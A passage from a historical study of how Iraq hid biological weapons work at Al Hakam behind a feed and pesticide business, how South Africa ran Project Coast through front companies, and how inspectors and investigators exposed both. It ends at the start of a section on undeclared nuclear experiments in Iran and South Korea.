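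Iraq declared Al Hakam even though no foreign government had identified it. UNMOVIC points out that Iraq could not know what defectors had revealed, and that it had to account for imported equipment. Iraq followed a similar policy at Salman Pak, its main research site. During the first biological inspection, in August 1991, it admitted military research there and declared imported items that outsiders were likely to know about, such as a fermenter and bacterial samples, but it did not admit to making weapons.

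Before the inspectors arrived, the staff cleaned the weapons sites, removed records and rearranged equipment. UNMOVIC dates the first laboratory work on feed at Al Hakam to 4 May 1991.

Inspectors first visited the plant between 20 September and 3 October 1991. Their hosts told them that it worked only on single-cell protein and had done so since 1989. As evidence, they handed over research reports dated 1980 to 1983, which most likely came from Al Taji. Iraq told UNSCOM the following April that work to turn Al Hakam into an operating feed site began in mid-October 1991, about two weeks after the inspectors left.

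Iraq later added other products to its cover story, first mentioning a bacterial fertiliser to inspectors in April 1992 and a pesticide in December 1992. UNMOVIC believes that Iraq added the pesticide because the feed story was not credible enough by itself. Like the feed story, the pesticide story drew on real research. Scientists at a biological research centre at Tuwaitha had worked on the pesticide since 1986.

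### The business in figures

By 1993 Al Hakam had about 125 employees, of whom 25 worked in production and 18 in research. Another 31 were guards, cleaners and other support staff. The workforce reached 210 by the end of 1995. Taha, who had led the weapons group, had been the director since April 1992.

Nearly all the feed came from brewery waste. Tankers brought the waste to Al Hakam, where the staff recovered the yeast and dried it. Attempts to grow yeast on alcohol produced only about 150 kilograms. The UNMOVIC figures below show declared output and Taha's estimates of what Iraq needed.

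| Product | Declared output | Estimated national need |
|---|---|---|
| Feed protein from brewery waste | 4.4 tonnes in October to December 1992, 9.8 tonnes in 1993, 6.1 tonnes in January to November 1994 | 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes a year |
| Pesticide | 40 to 50 tonnes a year from 1993 to 1995 | 800 tonnes a year |
| Bacterial fertiliser | About 160 litres in total | None given |

In its best year, the plant met about 1/20,000 of the feed demand its own director had estimated. Iraq blamed the breweries, which had cut output to a quarter of their pre-sanctions level, and a drier that kept breaking down for lack of spare parts. Both problems were plausible in a country under an embargo.

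Some outside institutions took the work seriously. The College of Agriculture in Baghdad tested yeast grown on alcohol as chicken feed and found it satisfactory when mixed with other feed. Another institute fed some of the yeast to fish. A dairy was trying out the plant's yoghurt cultures, and a bakery company in Mosul was testing yeast from the plant.

The pesticide contained a bacterium that kills certain insects and was aimed mainly at one that bores into maize stems. Most of it went to the Military Industrialization Commission, which sold it to the Ministry of Agriculture. The commission also owned the plant, so these sales are poor evidence of demand. Repeat purchases by farmers would have been better evidence.

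Iraq planned a much larger operation. It had its own factories build two five-cubic-metre pesticide fermenters, and expected one such line to earn enough to cover the running costs of the whole site. It also planned a feed plant around a 50-cubic-metre vessel. By the end of 1995 the shell of that building was standing, but it had no doors, windows, electricity or equipment.

Iraqi documents show that several state design offices and factories worked hard on these plans, holding meetings, setting deadlines and exchanging drawings. An Iraqi delegation went abroad in June 1995 to ask about buying a complete feed plant. In September 1995 a memorandum described the pesticide project as in "a true crisis," probably in part because nobody could supply suitable stirrers. UNMOVIC does not report what the engineers knew, but many of them may have thought they were working on an ordinary civilian project.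 If so, they would have answered an inspector's questions sincerely, as the pesticide workers at Omutninsk could have done.

### Would a feed factory look like this?

To assess a dual-use site, UNMOVIC recommends comparing its design, construction, equipment, staffing and budget with its stated purpose. It also recommends that inspection teams include specialists in the relevant civilian industry, such as single-cell protein, as well as weapons experts. At Al Hakam, this comparison raised serious doubts about the stated purpose, though some of the evidence was ambiguous and one part of it misled the inspectors.

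#### Size and economics

The vessels were far too small for the declared purpose. UNMOVIC reports Iraq's estimate that the planned 50-cubic-metre vessel would yield about 500 tonnes of feed a year. Meeting national demand, by Taha's figures, would have required at least 400 such vessels. Iraq eventually hoped to have about 10,000 cubic metres of capacity and expected this to produce 200,000 tonnes. At the yield Iraq claimed for the single vessel, that capacity would have produced only half as much.

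Taha also said that she had no definite plans beyond the 50-cubic-metre vessel, but a project list from one of the state design offices included a 500-cubic-metre feed system as early as October 1992. The contradiction may reflect poor coordination rather than deception, but it shows that the plant had no settled business plan. Inspectors had already noted that their hosts could offer no commercial justification.

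The plant was hardly necessary for making its main product. Taha said that collecting brewery waste would prevent pollution, because the breweries had been dumping it in rivers and sewers. But UN inspectors found that some breweries had the equipment to dry the waste themselves. Staff at Al Hakam collected the waste in fermenters, although the yeast had already grown at the brewery and ordinary tanks would have been enough. UNMOVIC takes this as a sign that the staff were using a production line set up for something else.

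The planned output of pesticide was more reasonable. Two lines could have produced about 1,000 tonnes a year against an estimated need of 800 tonnes, so inspectors had to look at the quality of the product to find weaknesses in the plan.

#### Site and secrecy

Al Hakam's size and location made little sense for a feed factory. It covered 18 square kilometres of desert, had no water supply of its own, and relied on lorries to bring in raw materials. UNMOVIC lists other features that inspectors noticed in September 1991, including air-defence units around the perimeter, bunker-style structures, and signs that Iraq had built the site in a hurry. The site belonged to the military commission rather than the Ministry of Agriculture.

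UNSCOM also looked for evidence that an ordinary investment would leave. According to *Al Hakam / Al Hakum*, Iraq could produce no public announcement of the plant, which it now described as one of the world's largest of its kind, and no document from the construction period that identified the project as purely civilian. No foreign contractor or supplier had ever visited. UNSCOM's chairman raised these objections with the Security Council in April 1995, in the report attached to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

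Taken together, these points meant that Iraq had to explain why it had guarded and hidden a feed plant it had never announced, but none of them is conclusive. Governments keep many projects secret, and Iraq had recently fought a long war with Iran, so it might have protected an ordinary factory against air attack.

#### The air filters

The plans for the animal house included fine filters for incoming and outgoing air. Iraq said the filters would prevent the spread of animal diseases. UNSCOM replied that a building for feeding trials would not need them, but one for experiments with infectious agents would. Information from the supplier indicated that Iraq had ordered a similar system for a laboratory building. Iraq denied this, and when UNSCOM asked for that building's ventilation plan, the Iraqis said they had lost the page.

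The equipment never arrived, and the staff fitted ordinary air-conditioning units instead. An inspector who looked only at the finished building would have seen nothing unusual. The order was better evidence of what Iraq intended, and UNSCOM could learn about it only from plans and suppliers.

The missing safety equipment also led inspectors to the wrong conclusion. UNMOVIC writes that they considered Al Hakam unsuitable for dangerous microbes because it had so little protection against leaks. They were judging it by the manufacturing standards they knew. Iraq later explained that it had accepted a moderate risk of contamination. The weak safety measures made the civilian story more believable, but they reflected only how much danger the programme's managers would accept.

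#### The pesticide

At Tuwaitha, a researcher tested samples from each batch on moth larvae. In the July 1995 tests, fewer than a quarter of the larvae died. He told UNSCOM that the pesticide was then too weak for farmers to use, but he had never followed up bad results with Al Hakam or visited the plant.

Farmers also complained, according to UNMOVIC, that they had to apply the powder by hand, one plant at a time, and that it was so fine that it drifted away in a cloud. Mixing it with water and spraying it did not work well either. Some of the pesticide's makers nevertheless thought that customers liked it. The factory planned a coarser version, so it had not entirely ignored the complaints.

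In 1995 UNSCOM had samples of the pesticide analysed abroad and found that nearly all of the bacteria lacked the gene for the substance that kills insects. It did not tell Iraq, and it did not know whether the Iraqi scientists were aware of the fault. The result looks like strong evidence that the pesticide was a sham, but according to UNMOVIC the strain may have lost the gene during production. One colony in the samples still had the gene, and UNSCOM had not sampled the original stock, so nobody could determine which explanation was right.

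Inspectors worried that the powder was fine enough to inhale. UNMOVIC thinks this was probably due to the clay mixed into the product rather than how the plant dried it. A factory short of parts and expertise could have made the same poor pesticide without any hidden purpose. The plant's capability was a clearer reason for suspicion, since UNMOVIC notes that a plant for this pesticide can make anthrax after minor changes. Pesticide production gave Iraq a reason to keep its equipment and trained staff, whether or not the product worked.

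### The growth medium

The evidence that most discredited Iraq's story was a material balance of growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to grow microbes. Countries can legally import it because hospitals use it to identify infections, and researchers and vaccine makers need it too.

Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (July 1995), a short news report, put the amount of growth medium unaccounted for at 17 tonnes. Hospital laboratories grow samples in dishes and small tubes, so diagnosing patients probably doesn't explain a gap that large. A vaccine factory could use much more, but it would also have production records and vaccines as evidence.

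Al Hakam's declared products could not explain the gap either. Its feed came mostly from brewery waste, and its pesticide bacteria grew on by-products of the food industry. Yet in May 1995 the site held more than 400 kilograms of a laboratory growth medium that, according to UNMOVIC, did not fit feed production. Iraq still had to explain why the medium was there, regardless of the national import figures.

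In the first half of 1995, UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had obtained, or tried to obtain, everything it needed to produce biological weapons agents. UNSCOM had documents from other governments to support this. Since Iraq could not account for all these items, UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had used at least some of them for banned purposes. From April onwards, Iraq replied that it would be ready to discuss the matter in late June.

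A material balance can show that material is missing, but not what anyone grew with it. Medium can spoil, be lost in a war or remain in a forgotten warehouse, and a government may keep bad records. The argument was strong in Iraq's case because the gap was large and several other findings supported the same conclusion. Taha's group had tried to buy large fermenters under a false description, and Iraq had already admitted to military research on biological agents.

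To check the production figures Iraq had declared, UNMOVIC later estimated how much agent Iraq could have made with the vessels it had and the growth medium it could not account for. It calculated that Al Hakam's vessels could have produced up to about twice the declared amount of botulinum toxin and about 40 per cent more anthrax than declared. UNMOVIC treats these figures as theoretical limits. It adds that Iraq may have felt little urgency between the end of its war with Iran in 1988 and its invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, in which case the declared figures could be accurate.

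### The admission and the defection

On 1 July 1995 UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, was in Baghdad for talks. That month Iraq first admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents in bulk at Al Hakam. UNMOVIC attributes the admission to pressure from inspectors, including their work on the growth medium.

Hussein Kamel, the general who had approved the site in 1988, defected in August. Iraq then declared that it had filled 25 missile warheads and 157 aerial bombs with biological agents and had secretly destroyed them all in 1991. It also admitted that it had made agents at a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah and a research centre at Al Fudaliyah. A later report by the United Nations (1995) acknowledged that much of the new information contradicted Iraq's earlier declarations and that UNSCOM would have to revise some of its assessments.

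Before Kamel defected, inspectors had already documented the site's odd features, the false certificate and the missing medium, and Iraq had admitted what the plant was for, so his defection did not expose Al Hakam. The inspectors had worked without a confession from an insider and with little physical proof. Samples from the equipment in 1991 had gone to a single outside laboratory, which found no weapons agents. The inspectors had relied on purchases, documents, interviews and the failure of Iraq's explanations.

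The inspectors knew much less about the finished weapons. In October 1991 UN chemical weapons inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs made for biological agents, but did not understand the black stripes and unusual internal coating on some of them. In 1992 inspectors counted the remains of missile warheads that Iraq described as chemical. They had no reason to doubt this description and did not test the remains for biological agents until after Iraq's admission.

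Inspectors had also missed the weapons work at two civilian sites, Al Dawrah and Al Fudaliyah, where it was harder to detect than at Al Hakam. A foreign company had built Al Dawrah to make a vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease. The weapons programme took the plant over in 1990, stopped vaccine production and put up some brick walls. Inspectors visited it repeatedly from September 1991 and recognised that it could make weapons agents, but they saw no change to its original design and judged it legitimate. Al Fudaliyah had needed hardly any changes. Both sites had served civilian purposes before the programme briefly used them, so comparing each site with its stated purpose gave inspectors little reason for suspicion.

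Iraq also gained time. Nearly four years passed between the first visit to Al Hakam and Iraq's admission. Inspectors visited once in 1992 and once in 1993, seeing only parts of the site each time, and regular monitoring did not start until 1994. Meanwhile the staff added products, equipment and trial customers. For most of those years the inspectors could not prove what they suspected, although UNMOVIC rightly concludes that Iraq could not completely hide its programme under such an intrusive inspection regime.

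### No proof of weapons work after 1991

After the weapons programme came to light, inspectors had to consider whether the feed and pesticide business had concealed new production. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq resumed banned biological work after 1991. Tests of the spray dryers at Al Hakam in 1996 found no trace of weapons agents. Samples from dump sites at the plant contained raised levels of anthrax spores, but Iraq had said it destroyed its old stocks there.

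Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had developed the feed business as a cover story to hide evidence of the weapons programme, save the buildings and equipment from destruction, and keep its technical knowledge. UNMOVIC accepts this explanation for the pesticide as well, and also cites the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched for banned weapons and reported in 2004. Hindawi told the group that the pesticide was unpopular with farmers and unprofitable, and a former agriculture minister agreed.

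UNMOVIC also leaves open the possibility that Iraq wanted Al Hakam to make civilian products whenever it did not need biological weapons. Al Muthanna could likewise make fertiliser and pesticide when it was not producing chemical weapons. Such a plan would explain why so many people put real effort into the expansion. It does not contradict Iraq's admission, since a plant that earned some money would have been an even better place to keep trained staff and equipment. The Soviet reserve plant at Omutninsk had worked in much the same way, but Iraq started with the weapons and had to add the civilian work.

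In December 1995 UNSCOM ordered all activity at Al Hakam to stop, including laboratory work and even report writing. The order also covered equipment that had never belonged to the weapons programme. In May and June 1996, Iraqi crews under UN supervision blew up the buildings and almost all the equipment, then buried the remains. They also destroyed equipment brought there from Al Dawrah and Al Fudaliyah.

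Iraq asked to keep three large industrial chillers for use in hospitals, and UNSCOM agreed. According to *Al Hakam / Al Hakum*, Iraq then moved one without the required notice and said it was for production lines at an industrial plant. UNSCOM installed a camera to watch the chiller. In September 1996 Iraq asked permission to move all three to hospitals.

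## Project Coast: South Africa's military laboratories run as private companies

Project Coast was the code name of South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programme under apartheid. The minister of defence approved it in 1981, and the armed forces formally closed it in January 1995. Its laboratories were legally private companies, with directors, share certificates and a few paying customers, but most of their money came from the South African Defence Force (SADF).

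The programme's official purpose was to protect soldiers against chemical attack and to find better ways of controlling crowds. Gould and Folb (2002), in *Project Coast*, conclude that in practice it concentrated on poisons for killing opponents of the state, and that it operated outside ordinary political, military and financial control. Chandré Gould had investigated the programme for the Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), which examined abuses of the apartheid era, and the pharmacologist Peter Folb had advised it.

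The fullest account of the companies is Gould's (2005) doctoral thesis, *South Africa’s chemical and biological warfare programme 1981 – 1995*, which draws on more than 50 interviews, military documents and testimony from the trial of Wouter Basson, the army doctor who ran the programme. Gould warns that the scientists wanted to present themselves in a good light. Very few documents from 1981 are public, so the official reasons for the programme come mainly from briefings that Basson and his superiors wrote in the 1990s.

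### Why the army wanted companies

In 1981 the SADF sent Basson to the United States, Britain and Taiwan to study other countries' programmes. He reported that other states used civilian front companies for all offensive research up to the point of making a usable weapon. Gould writes that this was untrue of the American, British and Russian programmes. Her claim seems too strong for the Soviet Union, since Biopreparat's institutes did pose as civilian ones, and she herself compares them with the South African firms. But Biopreparat was a state agency that hardly anyone in the West had heard of in 1981, so Basson was probably right about the Soviet Union by accident.

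The generals accepted his report. Armscor, the state arms company, was the obvious home for the programme, but it declined. Its managers said that the work was too sensitive and that they were already too busy, although they were buying equipment for the nuclear weapons programme at the time. A senior Armscor official later said the company had also declined because it would not take responsibility for a project it did not fully control.

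Running the laboratories as companies hid their link to the military. The companies could also import equipment that might have alarmed a supplier who knew it was for an army, which mattered more as sanctions tightened. Their scientists could keep meeting foreign colleagues and earn more than military pay scales allowed. The SADF could fund the laboratories from a secret defence account through a firm that looked like an ordinary business. South Africa had joined the BWC, and Gould argues that the treaty did not stop the biological work but influenced its structure, because the planners wanted to avoid detection.

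### The firms as workplaces

The minister of defence approved three front companies. Delta G Scientific worked on chemicals, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories worked on biological agents and animal tests, and Infladel handled finance and administration. Protechnik, which tested protective equipment, was a private business that depended on South African Defence Force contracts, and no minister had authorised it as a front.

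#### Delta G Scientific

Delta G began work in 1982, in April according to NTI's *South Africa Chemical Overview*. Its first head was Willie Basson, a chemistry professor at the University of Pretoria who was not related to Wouter Basson. His chemists worked first in simple laboratories at the headquarters of Special Forces, the SADF's commando arm, then in a house near the university, and later in suburban offices. In early 1985 the company opened a factory at Midrand, between Pretoria and Johannesburg, in an industrial area where another chemical plant would attract little notice.

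A Delta G company report from mid-1987 lists 165 employees. Gould estimates that about 20 of them were scientists, and she puts the total at about 200 when the firm left state ownership. NTI gives a lower peak of about 120. Delta G's main military product was CR, a powerful tear gas, and it had made about 20 tons by 1989.

Delta G also did contract work for industry. For example, it made a weedkiller for sugar cane in a building originally meant for treating waste. Gould says the company took on this job to maintain its cover. It is unclear what share of its income came from industrial customers.

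#### Roodeplaat Research Laboratories

Roodeplaat started in 1983 as a few offices in a shopping centre north of Pretoria, under the name Interlaboratories. The company then bought 350 hectares near the Roodeplaat Dam, close to commercial agricultural sites. It built in phases, starting with the animal centre, so that nobody would notice a high-technology laboratory. The laboratories were fully working from 1985. The staff disposed of more carcasses than an ordinary contract laboratory would, so the incinerator stood close to the animal laboratories to keep observers and satellites from seeing how many.

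At its height the company employed 11 graduates and 20 technicians in six scientific departments. Its first head, Daan Goosen, was a vet who had run an animal research centre at a Pretoria hospital. He and three other directors held equal shares. When they received their share certificates, they signed transfer forms with the date and the buyer's name left blank, so the state could have taken the company back at any time. According to Gould, none of them expected to profit from the shares.

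#### Infladel and Protechnik

Infladel passed money from the secret defence account to the two laboratories and managed their security. It also ran an information service with computer access to American databases, which only one other facility in the country had at the time. Jan Lourens, a former insider, said Infladel's name came from *in flagrante delicto*, Latin for "caught in the act". Official papers date its creation to between 1982 and 1988. Other firms took over its work in 1990.

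Lourens was an engineer in Basson's medical unit. He left in 1986 to start a company in his garage, and a year later turned its work on protective equipment into Protechnik, which tested suits and masks. He owned between a fifth and a quarter of Protechnik's shares, and a company in Luxembourg held the rest. Protechnik received just over 10 million rand from Project Coast between 1988 and 1993.

Protechnik made small amounts of chemical agents to test protective suits against them. Gould considers it the firm most likely to have spread weapons to other countries, even though its work was almost entirely defensive. Lourens told the TRC that he had helped to develop a nerve-gas shell for a foreign arms dealer, but said the firm never delivered it. No officer supervised Protechnik closely enough to stop him. Armscor bought the company in 1994, and international inspectors later visited it regularly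 under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

#### Disputed dates

Newspapers of the 1990s date the start of Project Coast to 1983 or the mid-1980s, probably because the laboratories opened then. It is also unclear when Basson's associates replaced the first heads of both laboratories. Philip Mijburgh, a doctor from Basson's unit and a nephew of the defence minister, took over Delta G, and Wynand Swanepoel, a Special Forces dentist, took over Roodeplaat. Gould dates these changes to 1985 and 1986 in some passages and to 1987 and 1988 in another.

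### How much of the business was real

Roodeplaat offered contract research in medicine, agriculture and veterinary science. Its staff called military projects "hard" and commercial ones "soft". Schalk van Rensburg, who headed its laboratory services, told the TRC that commercial projects grew from 5 per cent of the work to about 30 per cent, but never took more than a tenth of the budget. A count of projects would therefore have overstated how commercial the company was.

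A second estimate comes from files that investigators found after Basson's arrest. Goosen counted 203 project files, of which 26, or about 13 per cent, were commercial. The files came from trunks of Project Coast papers at the home of one of Basson's associates, so they may well overrepresent military projects.

Roodeplaat did not introduce Good Laboratory Practice, a quality standard for safety testing, until just before its sale in 1991. Gould says this made the company's services hard to market. An inspector who knew the industry might have asked how a contract laboratory had survived for six years without a standard that many of its customers would want. The missing standard would have been weak evidence of a cover, since a small laboratory doing early-stage research can manage without it, but the question would have drawn attention to the customer list, the weakest part of the cover.

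### Basson and the committee above him

Basson joined the SADF in 1979 as a lieutenant and was a brigadier by 1988. He found the first heads of both laboratories and was the only regular link between the companies and the generals. He formally answered to the Co-ordinating Management Committee, whose members included the chief of the SADF, the surgeon general, and the heads of finance and intelligence. He was also the committee's secretary and wrote its records.

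The surgeon general was officially the project's manager. Daniel Knobel, surgeon general from 1988, told the TRC that members of the committee lacked the scientific knowledge to discuss details. He said of Basson that "his word was accepted." The committee usually met once a year, mainly to discuss the budget. Knobel visited Delta G once, on a Sunday, and Roodeplaat twice, after working hours.

Some of the controls were never put into practice. A technical group was supposed to plan the research at each company, but many of the scientists who testified had never heard of it. The general who headed Military Intelligence from 1989 said he never attended a meeting of the security committee. In 1987 the defence minister, Magnus Malan, told a gathering of security chiefs that anyone who needed the new tear gas should contact Basson directly. Knobel objected that this exposed Basson too widely,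 and his superior replied that the minister had decided.

Several of Basson's superiors in Project Coast said that they knew less than he did, whereas at Biopreparat people with higher clearance generally knew more. The superiors had an interest in saying so after 1994, and at least one witness contradicts them. Lourens, who had designed devices for poisoning people, including screwdrivers and umbrellas, testified that he told Knobel about them in 1993. Knobel replied, according to Lourens, that the offensive side was not his project. Lourens then saw the chief of the SADF, General Kat Liebenberg, who told him, "those toys are mine, I want them back." Lourens buried the devices on his farm, and investigators dug them up in 1997.

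Gould thinks it unlikely that Basson alone could have evaded the SADF's normal checks, and that his superiors probably agreed to weak supervision so that they could later deny knowledge. The judge at Basson's trial took a similar view of the supervision, summing up the committee's attitude as "We give the money. You bring the product." He did not conclude, however, that the supervision was kept weak to allow deniability.

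### What the scientists were told

Everyone at the laboratories signed a secrecy agreement and went through security clearance, which should have suggested a military connection. Most senior staff at Delta G knew they worked for a military front and understood the work as crowd control and defence. Junior staff often did not know. Lucia Steenkamp, who did AIDS-related doctoral research there, reported to Basson every four months. She believed he was a client from Armscor and did not ask why an arms company would pay for AIDS research.

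Delta G also hid the identity of its chemicals from its own production workers. Staff removed the labels from raw materials and gave the products code names. They called methaqualone, a sedative that dealers sell as Mandrax, "MosRefCat", short for "Mossgas Refinery Catalyst", in case the plant's operators asked what it was. Nobody told the production manager what he was making, but he often worked it out.

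Roodeplaat's senior scientists knew much more. Goosen testified that he had understood from the start that the company would develop biological weapons. He and his colleagues agreed not to ask who would receive the substances they supplied, and wanted to know only the circumstances of their use. One chemist, Klaus Psotta, had tested the stability of a poison in whisky and tobacco. He told the court that, given the politics of the time, it was almost impossible to imagine any purpose for this other than use against enemies of the state.

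André Immelman, a director of Roodeplaat, said he began to doubt whether the work was legitimate some time after the mid-1980s. Basson assured him that the State Security Council had approved every project. Immelman accepted this, although he did not know what the council was. He recalled Basson also saying that the person who fires a gun, not the dealer who sold it, is responsible for its misuse. Van Rensburg chaired the committee that reviewed animal experiments, but he could not enter the laboratory where his colleagues carried them out.

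These witnesses had reasons to blame Basson, who denied much of what they said. Some could escape prosecution if the court found their evidence honest. Their accounts are more reliable where they incriminate the witnesses themselves, as Goosen's and Psotta's do.

Two microbiologists, Mike Odendaal and Adriaan Botha, described using the military purpose to get money for civilian research. After Swanepoel took over, the scientists received little direction and began to choose their own projects. Odendaal and Botha wanted to develop a vaccine for sheep, though Botha knew that the same work could lead to a dangerous weapon. The microbiologists added the phrase "has military application" to their proposals so that managers would approve them. Ovchinnikov had done something similar on a far larger scale when he presented genetic engineering to the Soviet leadership as a source of weapons. In both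 countries the scientists' interest in civilian research was sincere, which would have made them convincing hosts for an inspector.

### From cover to private property

Blank transfer forms could stop Roodeplaat's nominal owners from keeping anything, but only if officers were willing to use them. From 1988 the SADF prepared both laboratories for sale to the people who ran them. Ministers decided on privatisation in April 1990, and the sales went ahead by September 1991.

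*Secret chemical war remains secret* (Brummer, 1996) reported that leading members of the project acquired state assets worth more than 50 million rand for an investment of as little as 350,000 rand. In August 1991, on the day Roodeplaat passed to its new owners, the SADF cancelled a five-year research contract with the company and then had to pay the owners 32.6 million rand in cancellation fees. An investigator from the state's fraud office, the Office for Serious Economic Offences, described this to a parliamentary committee.

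*How the taxpayer footed the bill for Project Coast* (Oppermann, 1997) lists what each Roodeplaat shareholder paid and received. The table shows the four largest entries, with the return calculated from those figures.

| Shareholder | Investment (rand) | Payout (rand) | Return per rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contresida, a company | 13,000 | 4.67 million | About 360 |
| Wynand Swanepoel Trust | 12,495 | 4.5 million | About 360 |
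| Mrs A. Immelman and Mr D. W. Spamer | 6,500 | 2.3 million | About 350 |
| A church minister | 3,500 | 1.2 million | About 340 |

The accounts differ on the amounts. Oppermann gives a total of 18 million rand, but the payments on the list add up to less. Swanepoel told the TRC that he had invested 50,000 rand and received 4 million, 80 times as much. Gould puts Mijburgh's profit from Delta G at about 15 million rand and the cost to the state of privatising the company at 37 million. On any of these figures, people who had invested very little became rich when the state privatised its companies.

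#### What the auditors could see

The SADF employed auditors, but they had little to check because of the secrecy. Major Hercules Orffer of Military Intelligence testified that Basson would phone from his car, stop outside the office in Pretoria, hand him a brown envelope and drive away. The envelope contained instructions to transfer money abroad, often millions of rand, with few details of the purpose, and Basson's signature was enough to authorise the transfer.

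An internal auditor confirmed that the transfer papers had the right signatures and that spending stayed within the budget. He never saw invoices, and nobody counted the scientific equipment at Roodeplaat. The external auditor, Pierre Theron, never inspected any of the facilities. He told the court that in clandestine deals the project officer has to be above reproach, because an auditor usually has only the officer's word to rely on.

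Some officers objected. In 1989 the new head of Military Intelligence refused to remain responsible for money he could not trace, and the SADF's finance staff took over that responsibility the following year. In 1992 their chief, Vice-Admiral Paul Murray, asked Knobel for the project's contracts. He was told that the papers were in a safe somewhere, or that the only person with access was abroad. When Murray asked for the committee's minutes, he received a letter, written by Basson and signed by Knobel, advising him that there was no point in reading them.

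Secrecy protected the project from foreign banks and intelligence services, which might have connected a large payment with a supplier. Knobel defended the arrangements on these grounds, and his argument had some force while South Africa was under sanctions. But the secrecy rules also prevented the SADF from learning whether it had received what it paid for. Hennie Bruwer, a forensic auditor who worked on the prosecution's case, later concluded that about 37 million rand of the 341 million available between 1987 and 1993 had gone missing, but the court was not persuaded that Basson had stolen it.

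### How the programme came to light

Foreign governments had suspicions well before the public did. Gould argues that the United States knew enough in the 1980s to detect the programme, but said nothing because it valued South Africa as an ally against the Soviet Union and as a source of minerals. She infers this motive mostly from the general record of American policy.

Another warning could have come from a contractor. In 1987 Roodeplaat hired an engineering firm to design larger laboratories, and the plans referred openly to nerve agents and dangerous microbes. Gould points out that the firm had no obligation to tell the British government. Roodeplaat dropped the expansion two years later for lack of money.

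American and British pressure came late and in private. NTI mentions a diplomatic protest in 1992, after a suspected chemical attack on troops in Mozambique. Gould documents approaches that began on 11 April 1994, about two weeks before South Africa's first democratic election. The American and British ambassadors told President F. W. de Klerk that the country's declaration to the other members of the BWC was unsatisfactory. They also worried that Libya might obtain knowledge from the programme, since Basson kept travelling there. De Klerk replied that the research was a national asset and that he would not destroy it. The ambassadors raised the matter again with Nelson Mandela's government in January 1995. None of these approaches exposed the programme to the public.

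The fraud investigators started with the companies, and by 1992 they were asking why so many private firms had dealings with the project and who owned them. These questions required no knowledge of microbiology, and calling the work defensive did not answer them. When the investigators questioned Knobel, he had to get the explanation from Basson. Late in 1994 they asked the new government to let them follow the money abroad and to end the secrecy.

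The cabinet did not agree until April 1996. Mandela's government had not created Project Coast, but even then, Brummer reported, Mandela and his deputy, Thabo Mbeki, supported the head of the armed forces, who wanted to give parliament's accounts committee the details only behind closed doors. They argued that the cabinet had lifted the secrecy only for the fraud investigation.

In January 1997 narcotics police arrested Basson on suspicion of dealing in ecstasy, a drug that Delta G had made in large amounts, officially for crowd control. Shortly afterwards investigators found trunks of Project Coast papers. The government had by then rehired Basson as a military doctor. According to Oppermann, the deputy defence minister explained that this was meant to stop him passing secrets to other countries.

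Later that year Lourens applied to the TRC for amnesty. He named his former colleagues and explained how the companies were connected, which allowed the investigators to interpret the papers. Scientists, company heads, Knobel and Basson testified at the TRC's public hearings in June and July 1998. The companies' finances had shown that they were not ordinary businesses, but investigators needed documents and insiders to establish what the laboratories had made.

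The state then prosecuted Basson for fraud, drug offences, and conspiracy to murder. Judge Willie Hartzenberg acquitted him on 11 April 2002, after a trial of two and a half years. According to Gould, Hartzenberg accepted that soldiers and policemen had killed people, or tried to, in the ways they described. He did not believe them when they implicated Basson, because he thought they were trying to save themselves from prosecution. On the fraud charges, he found that a group of foreign companies that prosecutors said belonged to Basson had operated for the SADF's benefit.

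The loose supervision probably helped the defence, because prosecutors find it hard to prove that a man exceeded his orders when his superiors gave few and did not want to know the details. Basson kept working as a doctor. In 2013 the Health Professions Council of South Africa found him guilty of unprofessional conduct, but a court later set its proceedings aside.

### The claim that the programme was defensive

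South Africa has officially maintained that Project Coast was defensive. In its 1993 and 1995 BWC declarations, the government said it had no past offensive biological programme to report. The 1995 declaration described defensive research between 1987 and 1992 and listed two viruses among the organisms and toxins studied. Gould says that Roodeplaat had neither the equipment nor the skill to work with viruses, so the list either was wrong or referred to another laboratory.

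The claim has some support on the chemical side. South African troops were fighting in Angola against forces with Soviet equipment, and officers who found air filters and gas masks in captured vehicles feared a chemical attack. Protective equipment and research on it accounted for almost half of the 65.8 million rand budget for 1991 and 1992. According to NTI, Stiaan Wandrag, a scientist at Roodeplaat, said his main work was developing antidotes.

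But work on protective suits and training began in earnest only after 1986, about five years into the programme. A soldier who served in Angola in 1987 said his orders in a chemical attack were to dig a hole and cover himself with his poncho. The SADF's policy, as Basson presented it to senior officers in 1990, also allowed first use of chemical weapons against unrest at home.

The defensive explanation is much weaker for the biological work. A 1971 assessment for the military had found no present or expected biological threat to South Africa. Of the 177 files that Goosen classed as biological weapons research, 34 dealt with antidotes or treatment. Antidote research might need a small amount of poison, but it would not need the chocolates, cigarettes and bottles of beer laced with poisons or bacteria that appear on a 1989 Roodeplaat list headed "Sales", which prosecutors and the TRC also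 had.

South African officials later argued that any offensive work had been unauthorised and against policy. Few written orders exist, which makes this claim harder to disprove. But the SADF paid for the laboratory throughout, and the general who headed its forces in 1993 apparently wanted Lourens's devices back.

The United Nations institute that published Gould and Folb's book praised the government's openness about the programme and said this openness gave the government credibility in talks on strengthening the BWC. Three years later, Gould wrote that the government still held its position on the offensive work. She thought other countries did not press the government on this because they were reluctant to undermine South Africa's diplomats in those talks.

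## Undeclared nuclear experiments in Iran and South Korea

International nuclear inspectors have worked in Iran and South Korea since the 1970s, but both countries carried out nuclear experiments without reporting them. Iran tested equipment in a Tehran workshop that some accounts describe as a watch factory. The South Korean scientists worked for a respected civilian research institute. The BWC has no inspectorate, so neither Biopreparat nor Project Coast faced regular inspections while it operated. The two nuclear cases give a better idea of what a permanent inspectorate can find and how long it may take.

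### What nuclear inspectors check

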